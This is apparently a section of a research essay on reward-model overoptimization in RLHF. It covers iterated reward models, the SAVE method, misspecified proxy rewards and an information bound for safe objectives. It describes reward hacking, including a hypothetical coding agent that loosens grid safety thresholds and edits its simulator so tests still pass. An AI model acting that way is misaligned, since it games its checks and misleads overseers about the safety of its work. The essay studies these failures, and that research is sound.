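These results do not confirm the predicted gain of β*d* ln *k*. The formula describes a policy that continues from where it stopped, and the runs that did this performed worst. They overoptimized again in the second round, and their average gold reward never rose above zero in the third or fourth. The best runs restarted from the original policy, so their distances did not accumulate as the formula assumes.

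But the experiment isn't a fair test of the formula either. Each round lasted 6,000 PPO steps, long enough for the early policies to overoptimize, whereas the predicted benefit comes from keeping each stage short. The runs do show that a policy that has already overoptimized may not recover when given a better reward model. Starting partway between the previous round's starting point and its final policy worked better, but the runs that had overoptimized most still didn't recover.

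Wolf and colleagues also compared the whole distributions of proxy and gold rewards, since averages can hide differences among the highest-scoring responses. In every round, the mismatch grew again at high KL, and it grew fastest in the first round. This is compatible with the failures having moved, because problems remained even as the average gap narrowed. But the comparison doesn't identify which failures remained, so it cannot show whether they were new or milder versions of the old ones.

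### Training the reward model against the policy

In adversarial training, developers search for responses that the current reward model overrates, train the reward model on corrected labels for those responses, and repeat. A policy in training already does much of this search, because it is rewarded for finding responses that score highly.

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Flip Side of RLHF*, express the idea as a contest between the two models:

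$$\min_{\eta}\max_{\theta}\;\Big\{L(\eta,\theta) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\Big\}$$

Here *L* is the loss of the reward model (parameters η) on responses from the policy (parameters θ). The policy is trained to produce responses on which the reward model has high loss, without moving too far from the reference policy, and the reward model is trained on those responses. The paper proves that ordinary reward maximization also moves the policy toward such responses, but only if optimization exposes the reward model's errors and the loss is sensitive to them.

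Their method, SAVE, updates both models without new human labels:

1. The policy writes several responses to a prompt. The reward model scores each one and also estimates the average score for that prompt.
2. Responses well above the estimated average become positive examples, and those well below it become negative examples. The method discards those near the average.
3. The reward model trains to separate the two groups, and the policy then trains on the updated scores.

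SAVE raised a 3-billion-parameter reward model's average accuracy on six benchmarks from 76.0% to 77.3%. Continued training on existing preference data reached 76.4%, and SAVE with a frozen policy reached 76.5%, so responses from a changing policy seem to have helped slightly. A new policy trained with the improved reward model also beat ordinary GRPO, with a length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval of 54.2% compared with 51.7%.

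SAVE lacks the corrected labels that adversarial training needs to teach a reward model which answers are actually good. If the reward model overrates a fluent but wrong answer, SAVE can treat that answer as a positive example and raise its score further. The gains show that a reward model can become more consistent by training on its own judgments, but not that it has learned about its blind spots. SAVE also measures benchmark accuracy and final win rates instead of true reward at increasing distances, so these results don't show whether the peak in true reward moved.

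A simpler self-training method in the same paper pairs the highest- and lowest-scoring responses to each prompt and trains the reward model to widen the gap between their scores. This can go wrong when both responses are correct or both are wrong, because the reward model can then learn only superficial differences between them. With this method, accuracy rose from 80.0% to 81.4% on RM-Bench, which tests resistance to stylistic bias, but fell from 69.2% to 67.7% on JudgeBench, which uses difficult real-world responses. The average over all six benchmarks hardly changed.

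### Evidence that failures move

Other repairs have had similar side effects, such as the length penalty that made answers less accurate and the extra software tests that rejected correct patches.

These cases show that repairs can create or expose flaws, but not that they usually do. In the agent audit described earlier, stronger graders prevented most exploits without reducing task success. Researchers are also more likely to describe a repair in detail when it fails in an interesting way.

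A fixed evaluator can also become less safe as the policy becomes more capable. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) tested nine faulty proxy rewards in four environments. Each proxy weighted the right goals incorrectly, measured the right concept in the wrong way, or covered only part of the relevant domain. True reward fell in five of the nine cases. In four, the agent's behaviour changed abruptly as its network grew, so tests on smaller agents would have given little warning.

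This seems to conflict with the finding by Gao and colleagues that a larger policy did not overoptimize sooner. But they compared two language models at the same KL divergence from their starting points, while the earlier study compared agents of different capacities. A more capable agent might move further from its starting point, or find a strategy that a smaller one could not carry out. Neither experiment improved the evaluator and the agent together, as happens in practice.

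### How much information would a safe objective need?

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives the most general argument that a better reward model moves the failures. A consequentialist objective scores only the outcome, not how the agent achieved it. In one example, a coding agent manages an electricity grid under an objective that counts power cuts and requires the code to pass simulated tests. The agent reduces the count by loosening the safety thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns, then modifies the simulator so that the tests still pass. Designers could prohibit either trick once they knew about it, but they could not list every such trick in advance.

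The main theorem puts a lower limit on the information about people's true preferences that a safe objective must contain. Let *v* be the lowest acceptable performance, and *u* roughly the performance that results from optimizing an arbitrary objective. Let *p* now be the highest chance, for any single outcome, that a capable agent aiming for it could achieve it. Then the objective must contain at least

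$$\frac{1}{p}\left[v\log_2\frac{v}{u} + (1-v)\log_2\frac{1-v}{1-u}\right] \text{ bits}$$

The bracket reflects how hard it is to identify a safe outcome. The factor 1/*p* appears because the designers don't know which outcomes will be possible. Any particular safe outcome will usually be unavailable, so the objective needs a safe choice for each of many situations.

With *v* = 0.5, *u* = 0.01 and *p* equal to one in a million, the limit is about 2.3 million bits. A yes-or-no comparison supplies at most one bit, so the designers would need at least 2.3 million comparisons, which is a large but possible dataset. Marklund and colleagues suggest much larger numbers for the coding agent. Specifying a single outcome could take terabytes, and a safe objective might have to cover millions or billions of outcomes.

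The size of the limit depends heavily on how well judgments generalize. The theorem assumes that the value of one outcome reveals nothing about any other. A second theorem relaxes this by letting groups of similar outcomes share a value. If each group contains 1,000 outcomes that become possible independently, the agent can reach a given group about 1,000 times as often, and the limit in the example falls to about 2,300 bits. Marklund and colleagues argue that grouping would not help if similar outcomes tend to be possible or impossible together. That assumption about the world is plausible for some environments, but the theorem does not prove it.

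The theorem also assumes that designers choose the objective without learning which outcomes the agent can reach. Collecting fresh labels in rounds violates this assumption, because the designers see and judge what the policy has done. They could then concentrate on the outcomes that matter. But they can do this only after the policy has produced those outcomes, which may be too late if one of them is irreversible.

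The same paper also supports limited optimization. Its third theorem adds a KL penalty that keeps the agent near harmless, uninformed behaviour. Under a mild condition, any information about people's preferences, however little, is then enough for some objective and some strength of optimization to improve on that behaviour. The argument for relocation is therefore compatible with real gains at a modest distance, though it implies that unlimited optimization of a fixed objective eventually ends badly.

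Aouad and colleagues note that their model is close to Marklund and colleagues' model, yet their ideal proxy never makes the policy worse. The two models differ mainly in what they assume about choices the data don't cover. Aouad and colleagues assume that an unlabelled response is on average as good as any other, while Marklund and colleagues assume that an outcome chosen by a powerful agent with an arbitrary goal is usually far worse than doing nothing. The first assumption seems reasonable for a chatbot choosing between ordinary answers, and the second becomes more plausible for an agent that can change its surroundings.

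### An experiment that would separate the positions

An experiment would need to count failures at both the old and the new distance, and not just measure average reward. The gold-model design could be adapted as follows:

1. Train an original reward model and optimize a policy against it. Find the KL divergence at which true quality peaks, and have people sort the responses that the reward model badly overrates into types.
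2. Make two improved reward models with equal numbers of new comparisons. One set targets the failures from step 1, and the other is a random sample of the policy's responses.
3. Optimize a new policy against each, starting from the same reference policy. Save it at the old peak and again at its own new peak.
4. Have judges who don't know which policy wrote a response count the failures, rate their severity and note any new types.

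The judges should include people, because a gold model can share errors with the proxies. They would also need to see many responses, since it takes about 3,000 to have a 95% chance of seeing a failure that occurs once in 1,000. Repeating the experiment with policies of several sizes would help reveal abrupt changes like those found in the 2022 study.

If failures became rarer at the old peak and no worse at the new one, that would support enlargement. If the known failures disappeared but new types brought total harm at the new peak back to its former level, that would support relocation. The answer could differ between the two reward models, with targeted labels only moving the failures and broader labels reducing them overall. In that case, which responses are labeled would matter more than how many.
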